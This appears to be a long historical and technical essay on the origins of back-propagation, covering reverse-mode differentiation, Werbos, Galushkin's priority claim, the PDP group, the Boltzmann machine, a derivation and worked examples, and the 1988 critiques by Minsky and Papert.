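The values are computed from top to bottom and the λs from bottom to top. The number p affects r in two ways, directly and through q, so the λ of p has two terms. The λ of a can be checked by raising a from 2 to 2.01. The result rises from 54 to about 54.45, an increase of about 45 times the change in a. The formula given earlier for the error of a hidden unit is the same recursion, with the units' weighted sums as the numbers.

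One could also find every slope by changing one parameter at a time and repeating the whole calculation, which takes n + 1 runs for n parameters. The backward pass finds all the slopes at once. In *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, Griewank (2012) shows that if the calculation consists of additions and multiplications, the gradient needs at most three times as many multiplications as the calculation itself, however many parameters there are. For a network with 10,000 weights, the backward pass therefore reduces the work from 10,001 runs to the equivalent of about three.

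The saving depends on having one result, because the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of results. A network's total error is a single number, so it meets this condition. Memory is a more serious obstacle. The backward pass uses the values from the forward calculation to find the slopes, and it needs them in reverse order, so the computer has to store them all or recalculate some of them. Griewank says this was originally a big concern because memories were so small.

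### Gradients without the backward pass

Using a gradient and calculating it efficiently are different achievements, so credit for each has to be decided separately. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has written at length on the history of the field, distinguishes them in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). He lists a 1967 paper by the Japanese theorist Shun'ichi Amari, and work by Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus, among early discussions of gradient descent in multi-stage systems. For the efficient backward calculation, he cites Seppo Linnainmaa's computer code of 1970.

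Amari is the only person on that list from neural-network theory. Rumelhart said in a 1995 interview that he believed Amari had discovered the method too, but that Amari "didn't do anything with it". Rumelhart's own credit was at stake, so his willingness to share it makes his remark more credible. But the remark is too vague to establish that Amari had the backward recursion as well as the idea of following the gradient.

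### Linnainmaa and rounding errors

Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, wanted to estimate rounding errors. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so nearly every step of a calculation adds a small error, which later steps may magnify or shrink. Multiplying a number's error by its λ gives the effect of that error on the result. In the table above, the values multiplied by their λs add up to 396, so if each value may be off by 0.1%, the result may be off by 0.1% of 396, or about 0.4.

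Griewank reports that Linnainmaa recalled thinking of the method in a Copenhagen park one sunny afternoon in 1970. Helsinki's computer could not handle heavy jobs, so people there had to use a computing centre in Copenhagen. Linnainmaa included the method in his master's thesis that year.

The control engineers' formulas went from each stage to the one before. Linnainmaa's version works for any pattern of dependence, including numbers that skip several steps, as b does in the table, and it does no computation for connections that do not exist. In his timeline *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Schmidhuber says this was apparently the first description of efficient back-propagation for arbitrary networks of this kind, but notes that Linnainmaa did not refer to neural networks.

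Linnainmaa did not present the algorithm as an efficient way to find gradients either. Some of his results appeared in English in 1976, but they drew little response until Griewank telephoned him from the United States in the late 1980s. He had the whole algorithm, but there is no sign that it reached anyone trying to train a network.

Even he may not have been first. Griewank says that a Soviet researcher, Ostrovskii, had used the method some five years earlier on models of chemical processes, but Ostrovskii and his colleagues did not publish until 1971. Gary Hachtel and others used a version in the 1960s to improve electronic circuits. Atılım Güneş Baydin and colleagues, in their survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), credit Bernt Speelpenning with the first fully automatic version, in 1980. His program took a calculation written in an ordinary programming language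 and produced the backward calculation.

### Werbos at Harvard

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard, did connect the backward calculation with neural networks. Most of what is known about how he made the connection comes from his recollections in an interview with Olazaran around 1989 and another in 1993.

Werbos has said that he got the idea by turning Freud's theory into mathematics. By his account, Freud held that if A causes B, an association grows from A to B. An emotional charge on B then flows back to A, in proportion to the charge on B and the strength of the association. The product of that charge and that strength is one term of the backward recursion.

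Werbos said in the 1993 interview that in about 1971 he asked to use "this little method for adapting multilayer perceptrons" as his project for a computer course. One of the teachers was Yu-Chi Ho, who had written the standard textbook on optimal control with Bryson, published in 1969. Werbos recalled that Ho was sceptical and told him to prove some theorems first. Some researchers now cite that textbook as an early source of back-propagation, which Werbos found amusing.

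His thesis committee was no more receptive. He had offered it a whole model of intelligence, with the backward calculation as one part, and the members told him it was too complicated and that he should find someone reputable to support it. In the 1993 interview he named three people he approached:

- Stephen Grossberg told him that the work had either been done before or was wrong.
- Jerome Lettvin, who had studied the frog's visual system, objected to talk of motive and purpose in the brain.
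- Marvin Minsky turned him down in 1970 or 1971.

Werbos gave both interviewers much the same account of the dispute with Minsky. He said he could train several layers because his units were not on-off switches and therefore had slopes. Minsky answered that every modeller knew that nerve cells were on-off. Werbos replied that textbook recordings show volleys of impulses whose strength varies continuously.

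Werbos's two accounts differ on Minsky's motive. He told Olazaran that he had presented the method as a way around the conclusions of Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky called the work unpromising. In 1993, Werbos remembered Minsky saying that nobody would believe the two of them if they contradicted the biologists, and he thought Minsky was worried about his credibility.

Minsky confirmed that he had known of back-propagation and dismissed it, but Werbos is the only source for the argument about on-off neurons. While telling Olazaran that the field had lacked good ideas, Minsky recalled that "someone" had thought of back-propagation early. Olazaran suggested Paul Werbos, and Minsky agreed. He said the idea was trivial and that he had not considered it practical. He said it typically took 100,000 repetitions, the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive, and such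 methods usually got stuck.

Around 1972, Werbos wrote a paper of about 20 pages only about training a multilayer perceptron. He used units with piecewise linear outputs, which have a slope almost everywhere. He said the committee understood the paper this time and agreed that the method would work, but thought the paper too slight for a Harvard doctorate. He had lost his funding by then and spent three months in a slum apartment, living partly on soybean soup.

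Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the committee, rescued him. Deutsch had written a book comparing governments to nervous systems, and had a theory of nationalism that, according to Werbos, ten graduate students had failed to fit to real data. The usual statistical method was too slow. Werbos used the backward calculation to find the gradient, fitted the model, and received his doctorate in 1974 with a thesis called *Beyond Regression*. He also built the method into a statistics program at MIT, and liked to say that it was first published in a computer manual.

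In the thesis, Werbos calls the method "dynamic feedback" and describes it as a way to calculate derivatives with little computation. He told Olazaran that the mathematics there does "not elaborate on neural nets", although one chapter discusses them. His clearest publicly available early account of the method for neural networks is therefore the paper he gave at a New York conference in 1981 and published in 1982. In it, he considers physical networks of units working in parallel, and says that training them is feasible only with a backward method, because other ways of finding the derivatives take too much computation. Schmidhuber, in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, calls this the first application of efficient back-propagation to neural networks that he knows of.

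Werbos believes the idea then spread from him to the PDP group. He says he asked Charles Smith, a mathematician who ran a centre at MIT, to fund a project on it, and that Smith refused because Werbos was a civil servant. Smith then moved to a foundation that helped finance the PDP group. In both interviews, Werbos also recalled a stranger at a party in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who had heard of a new way to get all the derivatives in one pass.

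These stories show at most that the idea could have spread. Rumelhart told Olazaran that he had never heard of Werbos until well after the PDP group had published, and nothing in Werbos's account contradicts him.

### The claim for Galushkin

Some people give priority to a Soviet researcher, Alexander Galushkin. *Why the backpropagation algorithm became the "ignition button" of the modern AI revolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this case. It relies on his book *Synthesis of Multi-Layer Pattern Recognition Systems*, which went to the printers in Moscow on 28 February 1974, about six months before Werbos's thesis. According to the essay, the book derives the gradient for a network with any number of hidden layers, working backwards from the output error, and includes small examples with smooth units. The essay also mentions papers from 1972 and 1973 by Galushkin and two colleagues.

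If this description is right, Galushkin published back-propagation for neural networks before Werbos did. But the essay does not reproduce any of the book's equations, so a reader cannot tell whether the method uses the efficient backward recursion or calculates the gradient some other way. The essay is also unreliable elsewhere. It states that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams first used the term "backpropagation" in 1986, but later states that Werbos had used it in 1982. It also credits Werbos's thesis with a worked example of a two-layer neural network, which does not fit Werbos's own description.

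Independent discovery is more likely than not, although the essay's most ambitious conclusion is that a lead of six months "rules out independent discovery". A student in Massachusetts could hardly have found, read and used a Russian book in six months, and Werbos says he was circulating papers on the method in 1971 and 1972. There is also no direct evidence of a leak to the West, as the essay states. At best, its case supports one more independent discovery, a few years after Linnainmaa's.

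### Why neural-network researchers missed it

Leibniz had the chain rule by 1676, and by the 1960s engineers in several fields were using it to compute gradients through a series of steps. It could have given Rosenblatt, Widrow and the SRI group the method they were looking for to train multi-layer networks.

Much of their failure was due to the on-off neuron, or threshold unit. The height of an aircraft, the concentration of a chemical and the voltage in a circuit all vary smoothly, so people who worked with them had slopes to multiply from the start, while a network of threshold units has no slopes to multiply. Widrow later said that back-propagation would not have worked with his units because their thresholds were too sharp, and that no one at the time knew anything about using smooth ones.

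Rosenblatt had analysed output units with a continuous response in 1962, and the cells in Fukushima's cognitron gave graded signals, but neither man calculated the gradient for the earlier connections. Both were modelling the brain, and calculating exact gradients may not have seemed like something a brain would do. Rosenblatt had also convinced himself that no deterministic local rule could be guaranteed to succeed, and a gradient rule is deterministic.

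Minsky and Papert wrote in 1988 that everybody in the early days of cybernetics knew hill climbing worked on easy problems but nearly always became impractical on large ones. One danger, which back-propagation does not remove, is getting stuck at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights improves the result even though much better weights exist elsewhere.

But Minsky's experience seems to have been with a far slower method. In his 1982 paper, Werbos describes an experimental "jitters" machine of Minsky's that estimated one derivative per cycle by changing selected variables. Such a machine needs one cycle for each parameter before it can take a full step along the gradient, whereas a backward pass computes all the derivatives together. Someone who had watched the machine fail had good reason to doubt hill climbing, but less reason to doubt Werbos's method. Distrust can explain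 why Minsky rejected the method in 1970, but not why Widrow, who used gradient descent every day, did not find it.

Minsky also blamed slow computers. Papert thought the PDP group's experiments would have been easy to run in 1970, and he told Olazaran in an interview that anybody could have done them without much funding even in the 1960s.

A rough calculation supports Papert. For a network with two hidden units that learns exclusive-or, one forward and one backward calculation take perhaps 100 arithmetic operations. With Minsky's figure of 100,000 repetitions, the total is ten million operations. Large computers of the 1960s could perform 100,000 a second, so they would have finished in under two minutes. Raytheon's engineers were calculating flight paths on an IBM 704, the same model Kesler used to test Rosenblatt's procedure. Slow machines would have ruled out impressive applications,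 but they did not prevent anyone from discovering the method or showing that it worked on small problems.

Papert made this remark to argue against the importance of back-propagation. He said that everybody knew hill climbing and that it was not why the field revived. Olazaran answers that the method was far from obvious to the researchers of the early 1960s, who had tried hard to train several layers and failed. Olazaran's argument is stronger, because knowing that one should follow the gradient is of little use without a practical way to compute it for thousands of hidden weights.

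Neural-network researchers did not get the method from other fields because the fields were separate. If Werbos's memory is accurate, even Ho, who had helped to write the textbook on the control-theory version, did not recognise it when a student proposed it for perceptrons. The same barrier affected other fields. Griewank, a specialist in numerical methods, rediscovered the backward calculation in the summer of 1987, after a colleague at Argonne National Laboratory challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be calculated with about the same amount of computation as the function itself. By then, researchers had published the method in control theory, numerical analysis and neural networks. Still, most of its discoverers found it without help from other fields, and neural-network researchers could have done the same.

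The low standing of neural networks after 1969 helps explain why at least one person who had the method in the 1970s could not interest others in it. Olazaran makes this his main explanation, arguing that Werbos lacked the allies to overcome resistance to the whole idea. Papert, too, conceded that anyone who wanted to work on back-propagation then would not have got much funding. The field's low standing after 1969 cannot have held anyone back in the early 1960s, when money and enthusiasm were plentiful.

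Some of the resistance had more ordinary causes. A committee may reasonably ask for proofs, and a thesis with "the Behavioral Sciences" in its title is unlikely to attract engineers. Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, recalled that Werbos visited him in the spring of 1975 and lent him a copy, which soon disappeared under other papers on his desk. Kanal later wondered whether he would have read it if the title had mentioned training multilayer neural networks, or whether he was by then "so tuned away" from the subject that it would have made no difference.

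## Back-propagation in the PDP group, 1979 to 1986

By the late 1970s the few people still working on neural networks often barely knew of one another. Geoffrey Hinton, who had used networks to study vision in Britain, and James Anderson, who had modelled memory with them in the United States, organised a small meeting at La Jolla, near San Diego, in 1979 to bring some of these researchers together. Anderson told Olazaran that people there "were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it".

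The Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group formed in 1981 at the University of California, San Diego. Several of its members had a background in symbolic research. In the late 1960s David Rumelhart had taught courses on Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* and on a Minsky collection about symbolic AI, and his own research followed the symbolic work. He turned to networks after struggling with schemas, the large structures of stored knowledge that psychologists proposed to explain how people interpret what they see and hear.

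The group's early networks did not learn their features. Rumelhart and James McClelland built a model of how people recognise words, using units they chose themselves to represent letters and whole words. Rumelhart also worked on competitive learning, which resembles Fukushima's rule for the cognitron. Competitive learning produces feature detectors but does not ensure that they suit the task. The group still needed a way for the task to shape the hidden units, and Hinton thought he had found one in physics.

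### The Boltzmann machine

From 1981 to 1984, PDP members and a few others met about once a year. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman hosted one of these meetings at the University of Rochester in about 1982. An engineer he had invited could not come, and the physicist John Hopfield came instead. Feldman had never heard of Hopfield, whose talk "seemed very strange" to him. Hinton and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski were so excited by the talk that they went off to work on an idea of their own.

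Hopfield had described a network of threshold units in which every connection has the same weight in both directions. He gave each state of the network, meaning each pattern of units on and off, a number called its energy:

energy = (sum of θᵢyᵢ over all units) − (sum of wᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ over all pairs)

Here yᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, θᵢ is its threshold, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j. If the units update one at a time, the energy never rises, so the network settles into a state where changing any single unit would not lower the energy. Hopfield used such states as memories. But a network that never raises its energy can get stuck in one state when others have much lower energy.

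Hinton and Sejnowski made the units random. In their network, which they called the Boltzmann machine after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, a unit with weighted sum s switches on with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(s − θ)/T))

The number T acts as a temperature. If s exceeds θ by 1, the unit switches on with probability 0.52 at T = 10, 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.99995 at T = 0.1. At high temperatures the network therefore behaves almost at random and can escape a poor state, while at low temperatures it behaves like Hopfield's. The machine starts hot and cools slowly. If it stays at one temperature long enough, it reaches an equilibrium in which state A is exp((E_B − E_A)/T) times as likely as state B, where E_A and E_B are their energies, so low-energy states are the most common.

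This formula links weights to probabilities, and Hinton, Sejnowski and David Ackley used it to derive a learning rule:

1. Fix the input and output units at the values in a training example. Let the hidden units reach equilibrium, and record the fraction of the time, p, that each pair of connected units is on together.
2. Fix only the inputs. Let the hidden and output units reach equilibrium, and record the same fraction, q.
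3. Change each weight by η(p − q).

Raising the weight between two units lowers the energy of every state in which both are on, which makes those states more common. So the first phase makes the network more likely to produce states consistent with the right answer, and the second makes it less likely to produce the states it produces on its own. The weights stop changing when p equals q for every pair.

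While the correct output is held in place, the hidden units settle into states that fit both the input and the output, and the rule reinforces those states, so nobody has to specify what a hidden unit should do. Each weight change depends only on the two units that the connection joins, which is even less information than Rosenblatt had allowed his own procedure. Rosenblatt's theorem against deterministic procedures did not apply, because the units behave randomly. Olazaran calls the Boltzmann machine the first answer from neural-network researchers to the problem of training hidden units. Sejnowski told him that it overcame Minsky and Papert's conjecture about networks with several layers.

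It was also extremely slow. Each time an example came up, the network had to cool to equilibrium twice, and then run for longer to measure p and q. The weight change depended on the difference between these two noisy measurements. If p is 0.52 and q is 0.50, measuring the difference with a typical error of 0.01 takes about 5,000 independent observations in each phase. The network can learn from rougher measurements, but then the weights wander and learning takes more steps.

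### Rumelhart's rule and Hinton's objections

Rumelhart had a much faster method in 1982. He started from the Widrow-Hoff rule, which the PDP group called the delta rule. That rule follows the gradient for a unit whose target is known, and he extended it to hidden units by giving them smooth outputs and applying the chain rule. He called the result the generalised delta rule.

Hinton told him it would not work. His first objection was Rosenblatt's symmetry argument. The method does fail from some starting points, such as equal weights, but in practice small random starting weights easily avoid them, and a network that moves away from perfect symmetry does not return to it.

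Hinton also objected that the method would get stuck in local minima. This is harder to answer, because no proof rules them out. But the Boltzmann machine was not clearly less prone to this problem. Its noise helps the units settle into good states, but its learning rule also moves the weights along a gradient, which can lead to a local minimum.

The group put Rumelhart's rule aside for about three years, and Hinton worked on the Boltzmann machine. He came back to the rule when the Boltzmann machine proved too slow. The method therefore reached the PDP volumes late. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) first described it in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a technical report dated September 1985, whose cover sheet gives March 1985 as the start of the work. In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, edited by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), the report became chapter 8,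 directly after a chapter on the Boltzmann machine. A four-page account followed in *Nature* in October 1986.

By then two other people had published their own versions. David Parker described "learning-logic" in a 1985 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yann LeCun presented a related procedure, in French, at a conference in Paris in June 1985. Rumelhart and colleagues credit both in their report and call Parker's version similar to theirs and LeCun's "roughly similar". Rumelhart told Olazaran that Parker had also been working on the idea since about 1982. Olazaran found no open dispute over priority among the three groups.

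### Deriving the rule

The derivation needs only the chain rule. It starts with a network in which signals run forwards from inputs to outputs, with any number of hidden layers.

**Forward pass.** Unit j receives signals yᵢ from units in earlier layers and computes

sⱼ = bⱼ + the sum of wⱼᵢyᵢ over all i

where wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to unit j, and the bias bⱼ is a trainable threshold with its sign reversed. The output is yⱼ = f(sⱼ), where f is a smooth function. Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used the logistic function,

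f(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. It is the Boltzmann machine's formula at T = 1, but here it gives the strength of a signal, not the probability of one.

**Squared error.** For one training example with targets tⱼ, the error is

E = ½ × the sum of (tⱼ − yⱼ)² over the output units

**Error signals.** Let eⱼ be the rate at which E falls as sⱼ rises. Raising wⱼᵢ by a small amount δ raises sⱼ by yᵢδ, so E falls by eⱼyᵢδ.

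**Output units.** As yⱼ rises, E falls at the rate tⱼ − yⱼ. As sⱼ rises, yⱼ rises at the rate f′(sⱼ), the slope of f. Multiplying the two gives

eⱼ = (tⱼ − yⱼ) f′(sⱼ)

**Hidden units.** A hidden unit affects E only through the units it feeds. Raising yⱼ by a small amount raises the sum of each later unit k by wₖⱼ times that amount, and E falls by eₖ for each unit of that. Adding up all the routes and multiplying by the slope gives

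eⱼ = f′(sⱼ) × the sum of wₖⱼeₖ over all k

The outputs come first, then the last hidden layer, then the one before it, back to the inputs.

**Weight change.** Every weight moves by

change in wⱼᵢ = η eⱼ yᵢ

This has the same form as the Widrow-Hoff rule. Only the way of getting eⱼ is new.

With the logistic function, the slope is yⱼ(1 − yⱼ), so a unit can compute it from its own output. The slope is greatest, at 0.25, when the output is 0.5, and close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1. Weights into units with outputs near 0.5 therefore change the most. Rumelhart and colleagues thought this made learning more stable, but it also means that a unit learns slowly when its output is near the wrong extreme. Since a logistic unit can reach 0 or 1 only with infinite weights, they usually set the targets at 0.1 and 0.9.

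They also added momentum, which carries part of the last weight change into the next one:

new change = η eⱼ yᵢ + α × last change

They usually set α at about 0.9. When the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps build up to ten times their basic size, and when it keeps reversing, they largely cancel. This helps when the error surface forms a long, narrow valley, because plain gradient descent bounces between the sides and hardly moves along the floor.

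### One complete update

For the inputs 1 and 0, exclusive-or should output 1. When a network of threshold units got this wrong, the error did not show which weights to change. The network below has two inputs, two logistic hidden units and one logistic output unit. All three biases start at 0, the step size η is 0.5, and there is no momentum.

The forward pass gives:

- h₁ has weights of 0.5 and 0.3 from the two inputs. Its sum is 0.5 and its output is 0.622.
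- h₂ has weights of −0.4 and 0.2. Its sum is −0.4 and its output is 0.401.
- The output unit has weights of 0.6 from h₁ and −0.8 from h₂. Its sum is 0.6 × 0.622 − 0.8 × 0.401 = 0.052, and its output is 0.513.

The target is 1, so E = ½ × 0.487² = 0.119. The backward pass then gives:

- Output unit: 0.487 × 0.513 × 0.487 = 0.1216.
- h₁: its slope is 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235, so its error signal is 0.235 × 0.6 × 0.1216 = 0.0172.
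- h₂: its slope is 0.401 × 0.599 = 0.240, so its error signal is 0.240 × (−0.8) × 0.1216 = −0.0234.

These figures use the old output weights, so the program has to finish the backward pass before it changes anything.

| Connection | Old weight | Error signal × incoming signal | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ | 0.5 | 0.0172 × 1 | 0.509 |
| x₂ to h₁ | 0.3 | 0.0172 × 0 | 0.3 |
| bias of h₁ | 0 | 0.0172 × 1 | 0.009 |
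| x₁ to h₂ | −0.4 | −0.0234 × 1 | −0.412 |
| x₂ to h₂ | 0.2 | −0.0234 × 0 | 0.2 |
| bias of h₂ | 0 | −0.0234 × 1 | −0.012 |
| h₁ to output | 0.6 | 0.1216 × 0.622 | 0.638 |
| h₂ to output | −0.8 | 0.1216 × 0.401 | −0.776 |
| bias of output | 0 | 0.1216 × 1 | 0.061 |

So h₁ should have been a little more active and h₂ a little less, because h₂ lowers the output. The error signal of h₂ is larger in magnitude mainly because its outgoing weight is larger, whereas Rosenblatt's back-propagating error correction used only the sign of that weight. The same inputs now give an output of 0.538 and an E of 0.107. Training takes many passes because this improvement is small and the other three cases will change some of the same weights in other directions.

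### Exclusive-or, parity and other small problems

Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times. In the run they describe in most detail, the network had a single hidden unit, and the inputs also connected directly to the output. It took 558 passes through the four cases. The hidden unit ended up with a weight of −6.4 from each input and a bias of 2.2, so it is on only when both inputs are off. The output unit has a weight of −4.2 from each input, −9.4 from the hidden unit and a bias of 6.3. These weights give:

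| Inputs | Hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 1, 1 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The network learned to use a hidden unit that detects both inputs being off, whereas an engineer would more likely have used one that detects both being on.

Only two of the exclusive-or runs got stuck, both in networks with two hidden units and no direct connections. They ended in the same local minimum, where the output was right for two input patterns and 0.5 for the other two. One of these runs had gone through each pattern 6,587 times, and further training only made the weights larger.

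Parity was a pointed choice because it had been Minsky and Papert's main example. The networks learned it for patterns of two to eight inputs. With four inputs and four hidden units, one run took 2,825 passes through the 16 patterns. In the trained network, the number of hidden units that switched on equalled the number of inputs that were 0, and the weights from the hidden units to the output alternated in sign. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of this solution before they saw it in a trained network. Minsky and Papert had described essentially the same solution for Gamba machines in 1967.

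The encoder problem tests whether hidden units can form a compact code. Exactly one of eight inputs is on, and the network must switch on the matching one of eight outputs, but all the information has to pass through three hidden units. Three on-off units have eight states, enough to give each input its own binary code. The networks often learned such a code, but in the run that Rumelhart and colleagues print, four of the eight codes include a hidden unit at about 0.5, a value that a threshold unit could not have produced.

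They then narrowed the bottleneck to a single hidden unit, which took two inputs. It fed four more hidden units, and these fed four outputs, one for each combination of inputs. After 5,226 presentations, the single hidden unit represented the four combinations by the values 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The error had to travel back through two hidden layers, so the method was not limited to networks with one hidden layer.

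Mirror symmetry gave the neatest result. The network had to say whether a row of six on-off inputs reads the same in both directions, and it needed only two hidden units. In the version in *Nature*, Rumelhart and colleagues report 1,425 passes through all 64 patterns. One hidden unit's weights, from left to right, were about

14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

The two halves of the weights are mirror images with opposite signs, so any symmetrical pattern adds up to zero. Within each half, the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so each of the eight possible half-patterns gives a different total, which only its mirror image in the other half can cancel. The other hidden unit has the same weights with all signs reversed. If a pattern is not symmetrical, one of the two hidden units gets a positive sum and switches the output off.

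Adding two-bit numbers was the one problem that regularly produced local minima. With the minimum of two hidden units, about half the runs failed, typically giving 4 as the answer to 3 + 3. One of the hidden units can receive a signal from the other, and in these runs the wrong one had learned to detect a carry from the first column. With a third hidden unit, every run succeeded. Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that poor local minima occur mainly in networks with barely enough connections, and that extra weights provide ways around them.

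### T against C

These problems all used abstract strings of inputs. The T and C problem is closer to what Rosenblatt's A-units had to do. Each letter consists of five squares. The T is a bar of three with a stem of two, and the C is a column of three with one square sticking out at each end. Either letter can appear anywhere on the grid, in any of four orientations. Minsky and Papert had pointed out that the two shapes contain the same set of distances between pairs of squares, so a feature has to cover at least three squares to tell them apart.

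Each hidden unit received signals from a patch of 3 by 3 points, and the patches overlapped to cover the whole grid. Rumelhart and colleagues forced all the hidden units to share the same nine weights by adding up the changes that each one called for and applying the total to all. They note that Fukushima had used a similar procedure in the neocognitron. The tolerance of position was therefore built in, and the network had to learn only which feature to look for. It took between 5,000 and 10,000 presentations of the eight patterns, and different runs found different features:

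- **A spot detector.** The centre of the patch has a weight of 2 and the eight points around it have −1. At the tip of a T's stem, the centre is lit and so is one neighbour, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. Everywhere else on either letter the total is zero or less, because a lit centre always has at least two lit neighbours.
- **A bar detector.** A column of positive weights gives a total of 2 somewhere on every T but never more than 1 on a C.
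- **A diagonal detector.** Each T switches on five hidden units and each C only three.
- **A compactness detector.** All nine weights are −2, and a positive bias keeps the unit on unless the letter touches its patch. A T touches 21 patches and a C, being more compact, touches 20.

The spot and bar detectors resemble those that Rosenblatt designed by hand in 1962, partly from recordings of the cat's brain, but this network learned them without that information. The most common result, however, was the compactness detector. It is strange because each hidden unit responds only to the presence of some part of a letter nearby, and the network's answer depends on a difference of one in the number of units that respond.

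Rumelhart and colleagues attribute this to how learning starts. Random hidden units are as likely to push the output in the wrong direction as in the right one, so at first the error is lowest if the output stays at 0.5. The easiest way to keep it there is to switch the hidden units off with negative weights, and many of those weights remain negative afterwards. Gradient descent finds a feature that reduces the error starting from the current weights, which may not be the feature a person would choose.

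### The family trees

The strongest demonstration was in the *Nature* paper, where a network had to learn two family trees, one English and one Italian, identical in shape and with 12 people in each. Rumelhart and colleagues expressed the trees as 104 facts, each consisting of a person, a relationship and another person (for example, Colin has an aunt, Jennifer). Given the first two items, the network had to supply the third.

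The input had 24 units for the people and 12 for the relationships, such as father, niece and husband. Exactly one unit of each kind was on at a time. The person units fed 6 hidden units and the relationship units fed another 6. These 12 fed a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of 6 and an output layer of 24, one per person. Training took 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts.

The input contains no information about the people except which unit stands for whom. "Colin" is as different from "Charlotte", who is his sister, as from anyone in the Italian family. To see what the network had learned, Rumelhart and colleagues looked at the weights from the 24 people to the first 6 hidden units:

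- One unit had positive weights from one nationality and negative weights from the other.
- Another distinguished the generations.
- A third separated the two branches of each family.

Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position produced nearly the same pattern.

Representing nationality reduces the error because all of an English person's relatives are English, which rules out half the answers. Representing generation helps because a person's father is always one generation up, so the network can learn that once and apply it to everyone. The training data labels neither nationality nor generation. The network learned them because the same few features helped with many different facts.

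The trained network also got the four remaining facts right, though four facts are a very small test. The Mark I could not generalise in this way, because the person in a missing fact shares no input points with anyone else. Rumelhart and colleagues also made the weights decay slightly after every change, so that useless ones would shrink and the rest would be easier to interpret.

Hidden units are usually harder to interpret than the ones in these examples. The 1985 report says that in larger networks they are "not readily interpreted", and that the information is in the pattern across all of them. The printed examples therefore show that back-propagation can produce meaningful features, but they make its usual results look tidier than they are.

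The report includes one other test on new cases. A network whose hidden units fed back into one another received two letters in turn and then had to produce four digits. The first letter determined the first two digits, and the second letter the last two. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network by treating each time step as a separate layer with the same weights, so that they could propagate errors back through earlier steps. After 260 passes through 20 sequences, it completed four of five new sequences correctly. When they retrained it from different starting weights, it completed all five.

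### What was new in 1986

Gradient descent and the backward calculation both existed before 1986. In a 1988 paper that Olazaran quotes, LeCun acknowledged the method's history in control theory and wrote of the PDP version that "the concepts are new, if not the algorithm".

Rumelhart and colleagues added evidence about what hidden units come to represent. The earlier derivations show how to reduce an error, but people working on flight paths or rounding errors had no reason to ask what the intermediate numbers represented. The *Nature* paper emphasises this question, saying that "the ability to create useful new features" distinguishes back-propagation from earlier methods. The experiments also gave the first substantial evidence on local minima in such networks. Minsky, Hinton and others had expected local minima to be a serious problem, but they seldom were in hundreds of runs on small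 problems.

The presentation mattered too. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote for people who knew the perceptron's history, started from a rule they already used, and quoted Minsky and Papert's 1969 remark that the extension to many layers was probably sterile. They said they had "answered Minsky and Papert's challenge". Widrow later called the PDP publication the decade's most influential development in neural networks.

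They were less careful about Rosenblatt. The *Nature* paper says the units between a perceptron's input and output are not true hidden units, because their input connections are "fixed by hand". But the paper cites *Principles of Neurodynamics*, whose chapter 13 is about training those connections. The reference list of the 1985 report omits Rosenblatt. The report's main theoretical result is the efficient, local training rule that he had looked for, but they apparently did not notice that they had solved his problem.

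### The objections of 1988

Papert and Minsky replied quickly. Papert picked out the exclusive-or network, which he named Exor. He counted its 558 passes through four cases as 2,232 presentations, to learn something that a programmer could write in a line. "Smart or stupid?" he asked. He added that either half of the task, saying yes only to 1, 0 or only to 0, 1, is much easier to learn alone. He and Minsky had proved that combining two tasks in one perceptron can be arbitrarily harder than doing them separately, and he saw no reason to assume that the new networks avoided this problem.

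Minsky and Papert made the same complaint about parity in the epilogue they added to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*. Olazaran quotes their figure of 45,200 presentations for four inputs and their comment that nobody could say whether this was good or bad without a theory of why it took so many. They called back-propagation "merely a particular way to compute a gradient" and said that it did not remove the basic limits of hill climbing. They argued that in one narrow sense it was weaker than Rosenblatt's error correction, which always finds a solution if one exists for the weights it trains. Papert wrote that the whole theory might be "built on quicksand", because it rested on toy problems and no analysis showed that the methods would work on realistic ones.

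The number of presentations is the weakest of these points because it depends heavily on the settings. Yves Chauvin, a student in the San Diego laboratory, had found that a network with eight hidden units learned exclusive-or in about 450 presentations with a step size of 0.1 and in about 68 with a step size of 0.75. Adding hidden units also sped up learning. Minsky conceded to Olazaran that the standard of efficiency had changed. In the 1960s, he said, a few thousand trials had been the limit of "efficient", whereas a million was now "not so bad".

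The worry about scale was much better founded. At the same step size, parity with four inputs took about twenty times as many presentations as parity with two. Parity is unusually hard, because changing any one input reverses the answer, but Rumelhart and colleagues had little evidence that other problems scaled better. In most of their experiments the network trained on every possible input, so they could not test whether it generalised to new ones. They admitted that on small problems it sometimes found solutions that would not extend to new cases, and said that preliminary results on larger problems were encouraging. By 1988 supporters could also point to NETtalk, a network with 80 hidden units that Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had trained to pronounce English text. This was a real task, but it was only one example, and supporters still had no theory of how back-propagation would scale.

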